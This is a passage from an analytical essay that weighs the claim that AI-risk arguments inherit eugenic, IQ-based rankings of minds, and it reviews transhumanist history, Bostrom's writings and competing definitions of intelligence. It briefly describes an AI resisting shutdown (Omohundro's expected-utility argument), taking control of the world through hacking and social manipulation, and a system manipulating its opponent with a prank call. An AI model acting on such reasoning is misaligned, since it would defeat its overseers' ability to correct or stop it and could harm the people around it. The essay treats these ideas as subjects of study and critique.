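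According to the paper's outline on the website Globaia, Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Max More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1988, which gave transhumanists their first organised movement. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky were both active among the Extropians in the 1990s. Yudkowsky later founded the rationalist community and became one of the best-known writers on AI risk. Another participant, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" and said he wanted to create a "transhuman AGI".

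The later part of this history is well documented. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), a largely sympathetic account of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reports that Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and set up the institute in 2005. One of his first hires was Anders Sandberg, a fellow Extropian. In its early years the institute worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, including a European project on improving cognition. In the early 2010s the staff turned towards AI and largely wound down the enhancement work. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* grew out of a single chapter of a book he was writing on catastrophic risks. The best evidence for a link through people and institutions is that some of the same people worked on making humans more intelligent and later on the dangers of superintelligent AI.

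The earlier part, from Huxley to the Extropians, is weaker. Their institute came thirty years after his essay, and a shared word does not prove that they learned their ideas from him. In Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, Torres compares Huxley's hope that humanity would consciously fulfil "its real destiny" with the philosopher Toby Ord's wish for humanity to "fulfill our long-term potential", and calls the wording almost the same. The phrases are alike, but preachers and politicians have long told people to fulfil their destiny. Torres also notes that Huxley, after watching the rise of Nazism, came to believe that eugenicists should reject racism. So if transhumanists did inherit the goal of enhancement from Huxley, it came from someone who had tried to separate it from race science.

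*A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) begins much earlier, with a wish for new capacities that Bostrom says is as old as our species. He points to ancient burials and religious writings. As a founder of the movement, he has an interest in finding it more respectable origins than the British Eugenics Society. Still, the two accounts are compatible, because Huxley could have given a modern form to a very old wish.

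The important question for premise 2 is whether this line of influence passed on a way of measuring minds along with the goal of improving them. The best candidate is More's 1998 definition of "extropy" as the extent of a system's "intelligence, information, order, vitality, and capacity for improvement". More applied the term to systems of every kind, which is close to the scalar view. But the Extropians used "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy, a term from physics, and IQ does not appear in the definition.

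### Fertility and embryo selection

In 2002 Bostrom published *Existential Risks*, a paper that helped found the study of threats to humanity's survival, including AI. One threat he listed was "dysgenic" pressure. The word comes from the eugenics movement and describes a trend that makes a population's inherited traits worse. In a passage Torres quotes in Truthdig, Bostrom observed that in some places people of high intellectual achievement were having fewer children, and that over a long period humans might evolve into "a less brainy but more fertile species". Torres points out that fears of this kind once motivated forced sterilisation, which California carried out on some 20,000 people.

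Torres's quotation stops too early. Bostrom went on to largely dismiss the fear, writing that IQ scores had been rising for a century and that evolution was much too slow for a genetic decline in intelligence to matter before other developments overtook it. Even so, a founding text of the field took a worry from hereditarian research and used the eugenicists' word for it, "dysgenic".

Torres also sees a reference to race in the passage, because white people had lower fertility than other groups at the time. Bostrom does not mention race there, so this is an inference. The connection to race is more definite in a 2017 chapter, where Bostrom and Sandberg wrote that IQ correlates negatively with fertility in many modern societies and cited three papers from the 1970s and 1980s. By Torres's account, one of these papers compares the vocabulary scores of Black and white people and argues that earlier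 studies had missed the negative relationship partly because they left out nonwhites. The citation shows that Bostrom and Sandberg relied on research that used racial comparisons, but not that they attributed the racial gap to genes.

The most substantial text is a 2014 paper by Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman on choosing embryos for intelligence. If a laboratory could predict IQ from an embryo's DNA, a couple using in vitro fertilisation could compare their embryos and implant the one with the highest prediction. In a more speculative version, scientists would grow eggs and sperm from the stem cells of the best embryos, combine them into new embryos and repeat the process for many generations without anyone being born. Torres reports the paper's estimate that ten rounds could raise IQ by up to 130 points.

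A simplified calculation shows how such a large number can arise. Suppose that genetic differences among one couple's embryos would give their adult IQs a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The best of ten embryos would on average be 1.54 standard deviations, or about 11.5 points, above the couple's average. If every round of selection added the same amount, ten rounds would add about 115 points.

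Repeated embryo selection depends on three assumptions. The laboratory would have to identify the best embryo without error, but present genetic scores predict even educational achievement only weakly. Each new batch of embryos would have to vary as much as the first, although selection tends to reduce variation. The effects of thousands of genetic variants would have to keep adding up in combinations that no human has ever had.

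The unit is also a problem, because IQ measures where a person stands relative to other people. A gain of 130 points would give an average person an IQ of 230, or 8.7 standard deviations above the mean. On a normal curve, fewer than one person in 100 million billion scores that high, so a score of 230 has no clear meaning.

This paper is the best textual evidence for premise 2. It depends on hereditarianism about individuals, and it extends the IQ scale far beyond the human range. Bostrom also used its estimates in *Superintelligence*, published the same year, in a chapter on how an intelligence greater than ours might arise. But the paper does not depend on hereditarianism about groups, because its calculation compares the embryos of one couple. Bostrom's argument about AI does not depend on the calculation either, and would be unaffected if embryo selection did not work at all.

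Interest in genetic enhancement continues. Yudkowsky, among others, argues that governments should halt the development of more capable AI and that scientists should use the time to make people more intelligent, possibly by genetic means, so that abler researchers can work on the problem. Gwern's *‘transhumanism’ directory* lists his essays on both genetic enhancement and AI, including "Embryo Selection For Intelligence" (2016) and "The Scaling Hypothesis" (2020). Yudkowsky proposes enhancement as a response to the danger from AI, so if the genetics is wrong, his plan fails and the danger is just as great. But critics are right that some people in the field are still interested in hereditarian research on IQ.

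### Bostrom's email

The most notorious evidence is an email Bostrom sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996, when he was a 23-year-old student in London. The list was discussing offensive styles of communication. As an example of blunt speech he liked, Bostrom wrote that Black people were more stupid than white people, and said he thought this was true. He wrote that, from what he had read, Black people probably had a lower average IQ than humanity as a whole, and that IQ was highly correlated with what people normally mean by "smart". He denied disliking Black people or thinking it fair to treat them badly. He then used a racial slur to illustrate how most people would hear the sentence.

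In January 2023 Bostrom heard that someone was searching the list's archives, and published the email himself. He wrote in *Apology for an Old Email* that he completely repudiated it, that it did not represent his views "then or now", and that he had apologised for it within 24 hours in 1996. He blamed unequal access to education, nutrition and health care for some disparities in cognitive ability. He took no position on whether genes also contribute to differences between groups, saying that it was outside his expertise and that he would leave the debate to others. He wrote that he did not support eugenics as people commonly understand the term, although he favours giving parents wide choice in genetic screening, including for some kinds of enhancement.

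Torres concludes that Bostrom probably still believes what he wrote in 1996, but the apology is weak evidence for that. In it, Bostrom left open a hypothesis that has very little evidence behind it. It is fair to criticize him for this, but he could decline to reject the hypothesis without believing it.

Oxford University condemned the views in the email "in the strongest terms possible", EdCentral reported, and opened an investigation. The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of that movement's main organisations, called Bostrom's words "reprehensible", according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher*. The investigation ended in August 2023. In the extract Bostrom added to his apology, the investigators wrote that they did not consider him a racist or believe he held racist views, and that they thought the apology was sincere. Bostrom chose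 the extract, so it may leave out less favourable findings.

As evidence for premise 2, the email shows that one of the most important writers on AI risk had read claims about race and IQ by 1996, had accepted one of them, and used IQ to measure how smart people are. But this is evidence about the writer, and the email compares groups of humans, so a critic would still have to find the same reasoning in what he later wrote about machines.

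### IQ talk among effective altruists and rationalists

Torres has collected many other examples from the rationalist community and from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Truthdig quotes Zoe Cremer, a prominent critic of effective altruism, who writes that surveys of its members sometimes ask for their IQ, and that members show humility by saying how far they rank below the movement's leaders. Ough, who is much friendlier to these circles, gives a similar impression. Bostrom told him he had looked for "brainpower especially" when hiring, and a former colleague said of Bostrom that "the long tail of intelligence really is long".

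Cremer also describes PELTIV ("Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value"), a scoring system that the Centre for Effective Altruism tested. In the passage that Globaia reproduces from Gebru and Torres, she says that people earned points only for an IQ above 120, and that a candidate with an IQ of 100 would lose points. This is one former member's account of a trial, but if it is accurate, the organisation was using IQ to estimate how much a person would matter to the future. That is closer to what the eugenicists did with IQ than anything in the literature on machines.

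Some of Torres's examples show people relying on hereditarian sources. Sandberg and the philosopher Julian Savulescu cited *The Bell Curve* for links between IQ and poverty, crime and dropping out of school. The rationalist blogger Scott Alexander wrote in a leaked email that "human biodiversity" was "probably partially correct".

Other examples are much weaker. In 2019 Yudkowsky commented on falling IQ scores in Norway and noted that the decline also appeared within families, which ruled out immigration and "dysgenic reproduction" as causes. He was rejecting the eugenicists' explanation, but Torres treats the comment as a sign of eugenic thinking. The fact that Yudkowsky thought of that explanation may be some evidence for Torres's reading. Torres also lists several writers who appeared on Sam Harris's podcast after Harris had defended Charles Murray on it, but their appearances are not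 evidence of where their ideas about AI came from.

Together, the better examples show that many people in these movements admire high IQ and that some accept hereditarian claims about it. A community with these attitudes may well find it natural to imagine AI as having a very high IQ. This is plausible, but none of the examples tests it.

### Shared premises and separate creeds

Ozy Brennan's main objection to the TESCREAL label is that Torres treats people who share some premises as if they all held the same ideology. Brennan compares Yudkowsky, who wants an indefinite pause in AI research, with the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks delaying AI will lead to deaths it could have prevented. Both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI is one of the most important technologies for the future. Brennan writes that Republicans and Democrats would likewise look alike to a medieval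 peasant, because both believe in voting and the right to criticise the government. Someone can also accept the arguments about AI risk without being a transhumanist, and many people who work on AI have never heard of the ideologies the label covers.

Brennan's objection counts against inferring what everyone who fears AI believes from what Alexander or Sandberg believes. Torres partly concedes it, writing that not every effective altruist or longtermist holds the views in question, but replies that influential members express or at least tolerate them. Jaiswal reports that Gebru and Torres give a similar answer, that the ideologies still drive the race to build AGI. That could be true, since engineers can work towards a goal that their funders chose for other reasons. The objection is weaker against the evidence from the documents, because Bostrom wrote or co-wrote both the passage on fertility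 and the paper on embryos, and nobody has to attribute those ideas to him by association.

Transhumanists also reply that their own texts reject racism. Bostrom wrote in "Transhumanist Values" that racism and sexism are unacceptable. The World Transhumanist Association's FAQ, most of which he also wrote, condemns the coercion of the old eugenics programmes and "the racialist and classist assumptions on which they were based". Torres finds these statements hard to reconcile with the movement's behaviour. One member of the Extropians' mailing list wished for the separation of the races, and in 1997 a student Extropian group at MIT sent first-year students a pamphlet that called women and minority students there less intelligent on average. Torres acknowledges that some members of the mailing list objected to its racist posts.

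The declaration against racism shows that the movement's founders did not regard a racial hierarchy as part of transhumanism, though it can't prove that its signatories are free of prejudice. A critic who thinks that race science reached AI risk through transhumanism therefore has to show that it did so despite the official doctrine. Abbott also wants human enhancement, but traces that desire to socialist and anarchist utopias and urges other transhumanists to reject white supremacy and look for different intellectual ancestors.

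### Other ancestors

AI risk arguments also have roots outside IQ research. In 1863, six years before *Hereditary Genius*, the English writer Samuel Butler published a letter in a New Zealand newspaper arguing that machines were evolving and would one day replace humans as the dominant form of life. Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped found computer science, referred to Butler in a 1951 lecture. He predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, and that people should expect them eventually to take control. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, argued in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines than itself. Bostrom quotes Good in the first chapter of *Superintelligence*.

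The idea that a machine might pursue the wrong goal has its own history. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that if people cannot interrupt a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they want. The claim that such a machine would seek power owes much to decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some quantity, called utility. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro applied this to machines in 2008. If a system has a 60% chance of reaching its goal when it keeps running and a 10% chance when its operators switch it off, it does better by staying on, whatever the goal is. This reasoning ranks the options open to one agent and does not depend on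 any ranking of minds.

These earlier sources make it hard to maintain that the comparison between humans and more intelligent machines must have come from the mental testers. Turing made that comparison in 1951 by considering what machines could do, without relying on test scores. The documented links to IQ research remain, however, because Bostrom drew on both Good and the genetics of IQ in the same book.

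## How AI risk writers compare minds

Premise 1 of the charge is that AI risk arguments rank minds on one scale. Some do, but the field's best-known writers compare minds in at least four ways, not all of which produce a single ranking.

### Better at everything

The oldest of these definitions dates from 1965, when I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* also quotes his claim that such a machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In organism.earth's collection of his quotations, Good says the computers of his day were faster and more accurate than people at routine calculation but less imaginative.

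Good's definition compares the machine with people one activity at a time. If one mind does at least as well as another on every task considered, and better on some, it dominates the other. Dominance gives only a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs unordered. Suppose three minds take tests in mathematics, persuasion and programming, each marked out of ten. The last two columns give their weighted totals when mathematics counts most (weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2) and when persuasion counts most (0.2, 0.6 and 0.2).

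| Mind | Mathematics | Persuasion | Programming | Total, mathematics first | Total, persuasion first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 5 | 6.8 | 4.0 |
| B | 3 | 8 | 5 | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| C | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9.6 | 9.2 |

C dominates both A and B, so it ranks first under any set of positive weights. Neither A nor B dominates the other. A's total exceeds B's by six times the difference between the weight on mathematics and the weight on persuasion, so their order depends only on which of those subjects someone thinks matters more, and they tie if the two weights are equal.

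Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The definition requires a lead like C's over A and B. Seeing that C is ahead of both doesn't require deciding whether A or B is more intelligent. It doesn't depend on how the examiners mark each test either, as long as better work gets a higher mark.

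The definition differs from plain dominance in two ways. "Greatly" requires a wider margin than C's one-point lead over A in mathematics. "Virtually all" allows a superintelligence to lose at a few things, so someone has to judge which losses are unimportant. Bostrom also gave a looser preliminary definition, which he conceded was vague. Wilks (2019), in a lecture criticising the book, quotes it as requiring better performance than the best human minds "across many very general cognitive domains". A machine could meet that standard and still be worse than people at many things.

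Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent* (2016), gives the strictest definition of superintelligence. He grades a machine separately in each domain, from subhuman to optimal, and calls it superintelligent only if, in every cognitive domain, it is either far better than all humans or unbeatable. The second option covers tasks with a ceiling, such as noughts and crosses, where a machine can play perfectly but cannot beat a competent person.

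Chilson and Schwitzgebel nevertheless read Bostrom as ranking minds in a line, and their best evidence is the passage in which AI starts below the human baseline and later reaches it. That starting point doesn't require a single scale. Bostrom put the AI of 2014 below people "on any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability". People weren't better at everything, since chess programs already beat everyone at chess, but he could say that every sensible way of weighting abilities put people ahead. Similarly, if everyone agreed that mathematics mattered more than persuasion, they would all rank A, who is better at mathematics, above B, who is better at persuasion, without agreeing on exact weights.

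The claim that two minds are equal is harder to defend, because A and B are level only if mathematics and persuasion get exactly equal weight. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that for any formula that gives a mind a precise score, such as 3.56, another formula about as plausible will give a very different one. This is a strong objection to treating "human-level" as a point that AI will pass, but a much weaker one to "superintelligence", because all the plausible formulas would rank a mind like C highest.

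Other parts of Bostrom's book do not fit well with a single scale of intelligence. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a set of reading notes on the book, he expects AI systems to have very different profiles of skill. He lists six abilities that would matter to a system trying to take control of the world, including hacking, social manipulation and technological research, and measures each relative to the other agents around. He also distinguishes several forms of superintelligence, and *Superintelligence 5*, from the same series, points out how differently they would behave. Someone who thought ten times faster might find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching together would be only a little faster than one. It is not obvious what multiplying the quality of a mind by ten would mean. Bostrom is inconsistent on this subject, and *Critique of Superintelligence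 Part 1* names his treatment of the nature of intelligence as the biggest problem with his argument.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter set out to do what dominance cannot, and give every possible agent a score. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, begin with a definition in words: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then express it as a formula:

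Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent. It can be anything that chooses a next action on the basis of what has happened so far, including a person pressing buttons.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
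- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with every extra bit in the environment's description. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million. The agent's score is its average success across environments, with simple ones counting far more than complicated ones.

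Legg and Hutter say their measure compares agents "on a single scale", so premise 1 is true of this formula. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, would rank below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well, because Deep Blue can only play chess. Legg and Hutter do not know where a human would rank. Because much of the brain deals with information from the human senses, they suggest that a person might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms. The possibility that humans rank below simple software fits poorly with the charge that the measure inherits a tradition whose purpose was to rank some humans above others.

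They do not adopt the IQ scale either. They accept that IQ tests reliably measure something important in people, but they want a score that does not depend on a comparison group, because machines' performance could differ by many orders of magnitude and would keep changing as technology improved. They also warn that a machine built from tricks for answering IQ questions might score respectably and be nearly useless at anything else.

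Legg and Hutter did borrow from IQ tests to support their weights, which express Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They take a typical test question, the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected next number is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. Test designers count 10 as correct, which Legg and Hutter take as a sign that preferring simplicity is part of intelligence. This argument draws on how the puzzles work and has nothing to do with differences between people. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to tie intelligence to decision making but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor.

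### Why the formula's ranking is not fixed

A program's length depends on its programming language. Legg and Hutter therefore have to choose a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and measure every description on it. Changing the machine changes the length of each description by at most a fixed number of bits, which matters little for a very long program. But each bit doubles or halves a weight, so changing the machine can reverse a ranking.

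Suppose mathematics and persuasion are two of the environments. A expects rewards of 0.9 and 0.2 in them, and B expects 0.3 and 0.8. On the first reference machine, mathematics has a 3-bit description and persuasion a 5-bit one, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. These two environments contribute 0.9/8 + 0.2/32, or about 0.119, to A's score and 0.063 to B's. On a second machine the description lengths are swapped, so A gets 0.053 and B gets 0.109. If the two agents do equally well everywhere else, B now scores higher than A overall, although neither agent has changed.

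Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the choice of reference machine can change how agents rank, but they expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the machine is simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, later proved that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine gives that agent very nearly the highest possible score. They choose a machine on which one particular environment has an extremely short description. That environment gives high rewards as long as the agent sticks to the favoured behaviour, and gives no reward ever again after the first departure from it.

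Leike and Hutter consider such machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one, and they conclude that scores of this kind are "entirely subjective". *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) also objects that almost all environments need descriptions longer than 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost completely on those that need 100 bits or fewer.

Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent dominates any other if the tasks include every environment that a computer can simulate. Their proof takes two agents that behave differently, finds a point where they make different choices, and constructs an environment that from then on gives full reward for one agent's choice and nothing for the other's. Such an environment can be built to favor either agent, so each beats the other somewhere. Under the definitions based on dominance, a superintelligence can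 therefore dominate humans only over a limited set of tasks. Bostrom limits the tasks to those "of interest", and somebody has to decide which ones qualify, though that takes less agreement than a full set of weights would.

Writers on AI risk cannot use Legg and Hutter's formula to rank real systems, because no program can calculate K for every environment. They usually borrow Legg and Hutter's verbal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This definition makes intelligence a matter of degree but does not specify how to weigh one environment against another.

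### Steering the future

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as the power to steer the future towards outcomes that the agent prefers. *Plenty of room above us* uses his short version, "efficient cross-domain optimization". In 2008 Yudkowsky proposed measuring this power in bits. An observer ranks the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and works out what fraction are at least as good as the one the agent achieved. If the fraction is 1 in 1,024, the agent has halved the possibilities ten times, and its optimisation power is 10 bits.

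This gives a single number, but only for one agent's preferences over one set of outcomes. Yudkowsky explains the other part of the definition, "cross-domain", with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo steers towards winning positions by choosing legal moves, and it has no information about anything outside the game. A more general system with the same goal might learn that its opponent was human, that humans play worse when tired and that a ringing telephone wakes them. It could then arrange a prank call the night before the match.

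A system that can do everything AlphaGo does and also make plans that involve telephones and human psychology is more general than AlphaGo. But if one program only plays Go and another only makes phone calls, neither is more general than the other, so breadth alone gives only a partial order. A full ranking would require adding up bits from different domains, which raises the same question about weights as before.

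Ranking minds on a single scale is harder still because the main definitions of intelligence differ on whether efficiency counts. Legg and Hutter say it does not. They write that if a rat had human-level abilities, we would not call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Under Yudkowsky's definition, the rat would be more intelligent, since it would achieve the same results with fewer resources.

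### General intelligence and g

Yudkowsky answers the charge about IQ most directly in *General intelligence*, an entry on LessWrong, the main rationalist website. He observes that bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, while a human can look at both and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb structure inside. By "general intelligence" he means whatever lets humans learn so many things that evolution never prepared them for. He says this is a separate concept from g, which describes differences among humans. AI researchers, he says, are looking for the factor that separates humans from chimpanzees.

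He compares this to inventing the aeroplane. Someone trying to build the first one should ask how birds stay up at all. It would not help to measure many pigeons and extract a central "Fly-Q" that predicts how fast each one flies and how tightly it turns.

The distinction between what makes people differ from one another and what separates humans from other animals is sound. Spearman found that pupils' marks in French and English correlated at 0.67, so either set accounted for about 45% of the variance in the other (0.67² is roughly 0.45). The correlation helps a teacher predict a boy's English mark from his French mark, but it does not explain why boys can learn French and chimpanzees cannot. An ability that everyone had to the same degree would create no differences in test scores and so could not contribute to g, even if it were the most important difference between humans and every other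 animal.

Yudkowsky concedes that g is some evidence for general intelligence, because if general intelligence did not exist, IQ probably wouldn't either. He says the same of the mathematician John von Neumann, who outdid his colleagues in several fields. He regards both as much weaker evidence than the comparison with chimpanzees, which cannot land probes on Mars or prove Fermat's Last Theorem. He would therefore lose only a minor argument if psychologists abandoned g. Even treating g as weak evidence may be too generous, since Thomson's model yields the same correlations without any single general ability.

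Bostrom (2009), in a short essay also called *Superintelligence*, similarly attributes humanity's position on Earth to the ingenuity of its brains, not to strong muscles or sharp teeth. This compares species, and it would hold just as well if every human had the same IQ.

Yudkowsky also distinguishes how general a mind is from how well it performs. Evolution gave humans special equipment for running, throwing stones and outwitting one another, and he thinks a machine without it might be highly general and still weaker than a person overall. He therefore advises against treating AGI as a synonym for human-level AI. On this view, a mind has at least two properties that can vary separately, so a single scale can't capture both. Whether different abilities do tend to rise together, in animals or in machines, is a separate empirical question.

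### The line from the mouse to Einstein

Critics can reply that Yudkowsky's best-known picture of intelligence ranks human beings. In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), he describes two diagrams from his lectures. One shows the scale of intelligence as he thinks most people imagine it, with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. The other puts a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the left-hand end of a line that continues far to the right. He calls the distance between the two humans "tiny, in the space of brain designs", because both brains have the same parts. Bostrom adopted the comparison in his book. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) reports that Bostrom expects the gap between the village idiot and Einstein to be smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence.

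This scalar view assumes more than an order. Yudkowsky and Bostrom say that one gap between minds is smaller than another, which requires distances, and nobody has measured them. *What is superintelligence?* (2016), an introduction for general readers, gives rats 10 points, chimpanzees 30, the village idiot 60, average humans 100 and Einstein 200. Humans span 140 points on that scale and only 50 separate the rat from the village idiot, whereas on Yudkowsky's line the human range is the smaller of the two. The introduction calls its units "IQ", evidently because that was the most readily available scale, but warns in capital letters that this is not how IQ works.

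The critics can also point to the wording, since American psychologists once used "idiot" as the formal name for people with the lowest test results. Yudkowsky also suggests that "minor genetic differences" may separate Einstein from the village idiot, which is a mild form of hereditarianism about individuals. He says that his concept of general intelligence does not concern differences among humans, but he illustrates it by ranking one human above another and offers genes as a possible reason.

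These points are fair, but Yudkowsky drew his diagram of intelligence to make human differences look small. Terman and Brigham needed those differences to be large, because they wanted governments and schools to act on them. Yudkowsky tells readers that a chimpanzee could not tell Einstein from the village idiot, and that our descendants may not see much of a difference either. When he showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be much further to the right, which would have widened the gap between a genius and everyone else.

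In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), Ben Goertzel complains of an "elitist strain" in Bostrom and Yudkowsky, citing their sympathy for the idea that a small elite should develop advanced AI in secret. Yet he fully accepts their claim that a superintelligence would differ from us far more than Einstein differs from the village idiot. The elitism he objects to concerns who should control the technology, and a person can reject it and still place the village idiot, Einstein and a superintelligence on one line of intelligence.

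Writers have used the line to support two conclusions. One is that minds far more capable than any human are possible. This argument doesn't need the two human figures, because a single mark labelled "humans" would work as well. But extending the line to the right is not evidence that any mind could exist there. Yudkowsky fills the space with minds from science fiction and admits that arguing from them would be a fallacy. *Plenty of room above us* offers better reasons by describing two limits on human brains that machines don't share. Neurons fire slowly, and the skull has to fit through the birth canal.

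The other conclusion, that AI would pass through the human range very quickly, has held up badly. This one does depend on comparing the two humans. The argument is that their brains are nearly identical, so the range between them must be narrow and a machine will cross it almost at once. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* sets out this reasoning and rejects it, because similar designs can perform very differently. A car with a cut fuel line is almost identical to a working car, but it does not move. Yudkowsky has since acknowledged that he was wrong about how long AI would take to get from the apparent level of the village idiot to that of Einstein, though he did not withdraw his claim about the space above them.

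## Can different minds be ranked on one scale?

Yudkowsky places every mind on a single line that runs from the mouse to Einstein. Many critics think there is no such line, and their objection would stand even if no eugenicist had ever used an IQ test. If they are right, any argument that needs the line is mistaken.

### The ladder

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, wrote the best-known version of the objection in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium in 2017. He complains that technical people picture intelligence as something like loudness, with a small animal at the quiet end and a genius at the loud end. He thinks this repeats the old mistake of seeing evolution as a ladder that climbs from fish through reptiles and mammals to people. Every species alive today comes from an unbroken line of ancestors going back three billion years, so a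 cockroach is as evolved as a human. Kelly then names eight animals, including a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla, and points out that nobody has a measurement that would rank them by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is far worse than people at most other things.

Kelly's animal examples suggest that some pairs of minds can't be ranked, but they don't show that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept, as he concludes. Anyone who ranks one mind above another only when it is at least as good at everything and better at something already accepts that some pairs can't be ranked. A machine that did better than people at everything they cared about would still be smarter than them in a meaningful sense.

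Kelly therefore needs a reason to think that nobody will build such a machine. He argues that engineers always face trade-offs, so a general-purpose mind will do many things passably but lose to a specialist at each. After two centuries of industry, he notes, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. But a trade-off limits what an engineer can do with fixed resources. A modern phone takes better photographs than an early digital camera and does sums faster than a pocket calculator from the same era, because it has far more computing power than either. A superintelligence would also only have to beat people, who are generalists themselves, rather than every specialised machine.

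### Why the weights are arbitrary

Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a more careful case against a single scale. Their argument has five steps:

1. Intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and a mind is more general if it can do this across a wider range of them.
2. The possible goals and environments are enormously varied, and a mind that succeeds with some may fail with others.
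3. To give a mind one score, somebody has to sort goals and environments into types, decide how much each type counts, and combine the results.
4. There is no neutral way to do this. A list of the tasks that people value will favour people.
5. One real underlying ability, responsible for success across many domains, could partly solve the problem, but it is not clear that any such ability exists.

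They conclude that any overall score is an artificial composite, one of many that would be equally reasonable.

To support the fourth step, they compare humans with dolphins. It would be unfair for a dolphin to call people stupid because people can't communicate by echolocation, and it is similarly unfair for people to judge a driverless car by how well it plays chess. For the fifth step, they use the example of vision. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but there is no obvious reason to consider it the same ability as solving verbal puzzles. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can already score above the human average on IQ tests, but this doesn't settle the matter. Doing well on the puzzles may go along with broader abilities in people, but a correlation found in one species may not hold for a machine.

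The first three steps are hard to dispute. Legg and Hutter accepted something close to them and tried to avoid the fourth by weighting environments according to their simplicity. But the weights depend on an arbitrary choice of reference machine, which is a problem for this approach.

Even with arbitrary weights, however, two minds can be ranked if all reasonable composites put them in the same order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that chess programs and driverless cars are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. How often composites agree depends on how closely different abilities correlate, which researchers can measure.

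### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, said in an interview that general intelligence does not exist. He thinks people are highly specialised and seem general to themselves only because they cannot imagine the problems that are beyond them. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis said that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but that a human brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

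LeCun answered by calculating that human brains can perform almost none of the possible visual tasks. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each fibre is either on or off, the eye can send 2^1,000,000 different signals. A simple visual task assigns yes or no to each signal, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible tasks. A brain has about 10^14 connections. If 32 bits are enough to describe each one, there are at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) different brains, and they can carry out at most that many tasks between them. The exponent in the number of tasks has more than 300,000 digits, compared with 16 digits for the exponent in the number of brains.

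The calculation is correct, but almost all of those tasks are random patterns that nobody would want to recognise. People can be specialised relative to all mathematically possible problems and still be very versatile with the problems they actually meet. LeCun himself said the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, and he has long predicted that machines will eventually surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent. One can therefore deny that general intelligence exists and still expect machines to surpass humans.

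### Factor analyses of AI models

Researchers have begun to measure how strongly the abilities of AI systems correlate with one another. They use the methods psychologists use to extract g, but they test AI models instead of people and use benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, instead of mental tests.

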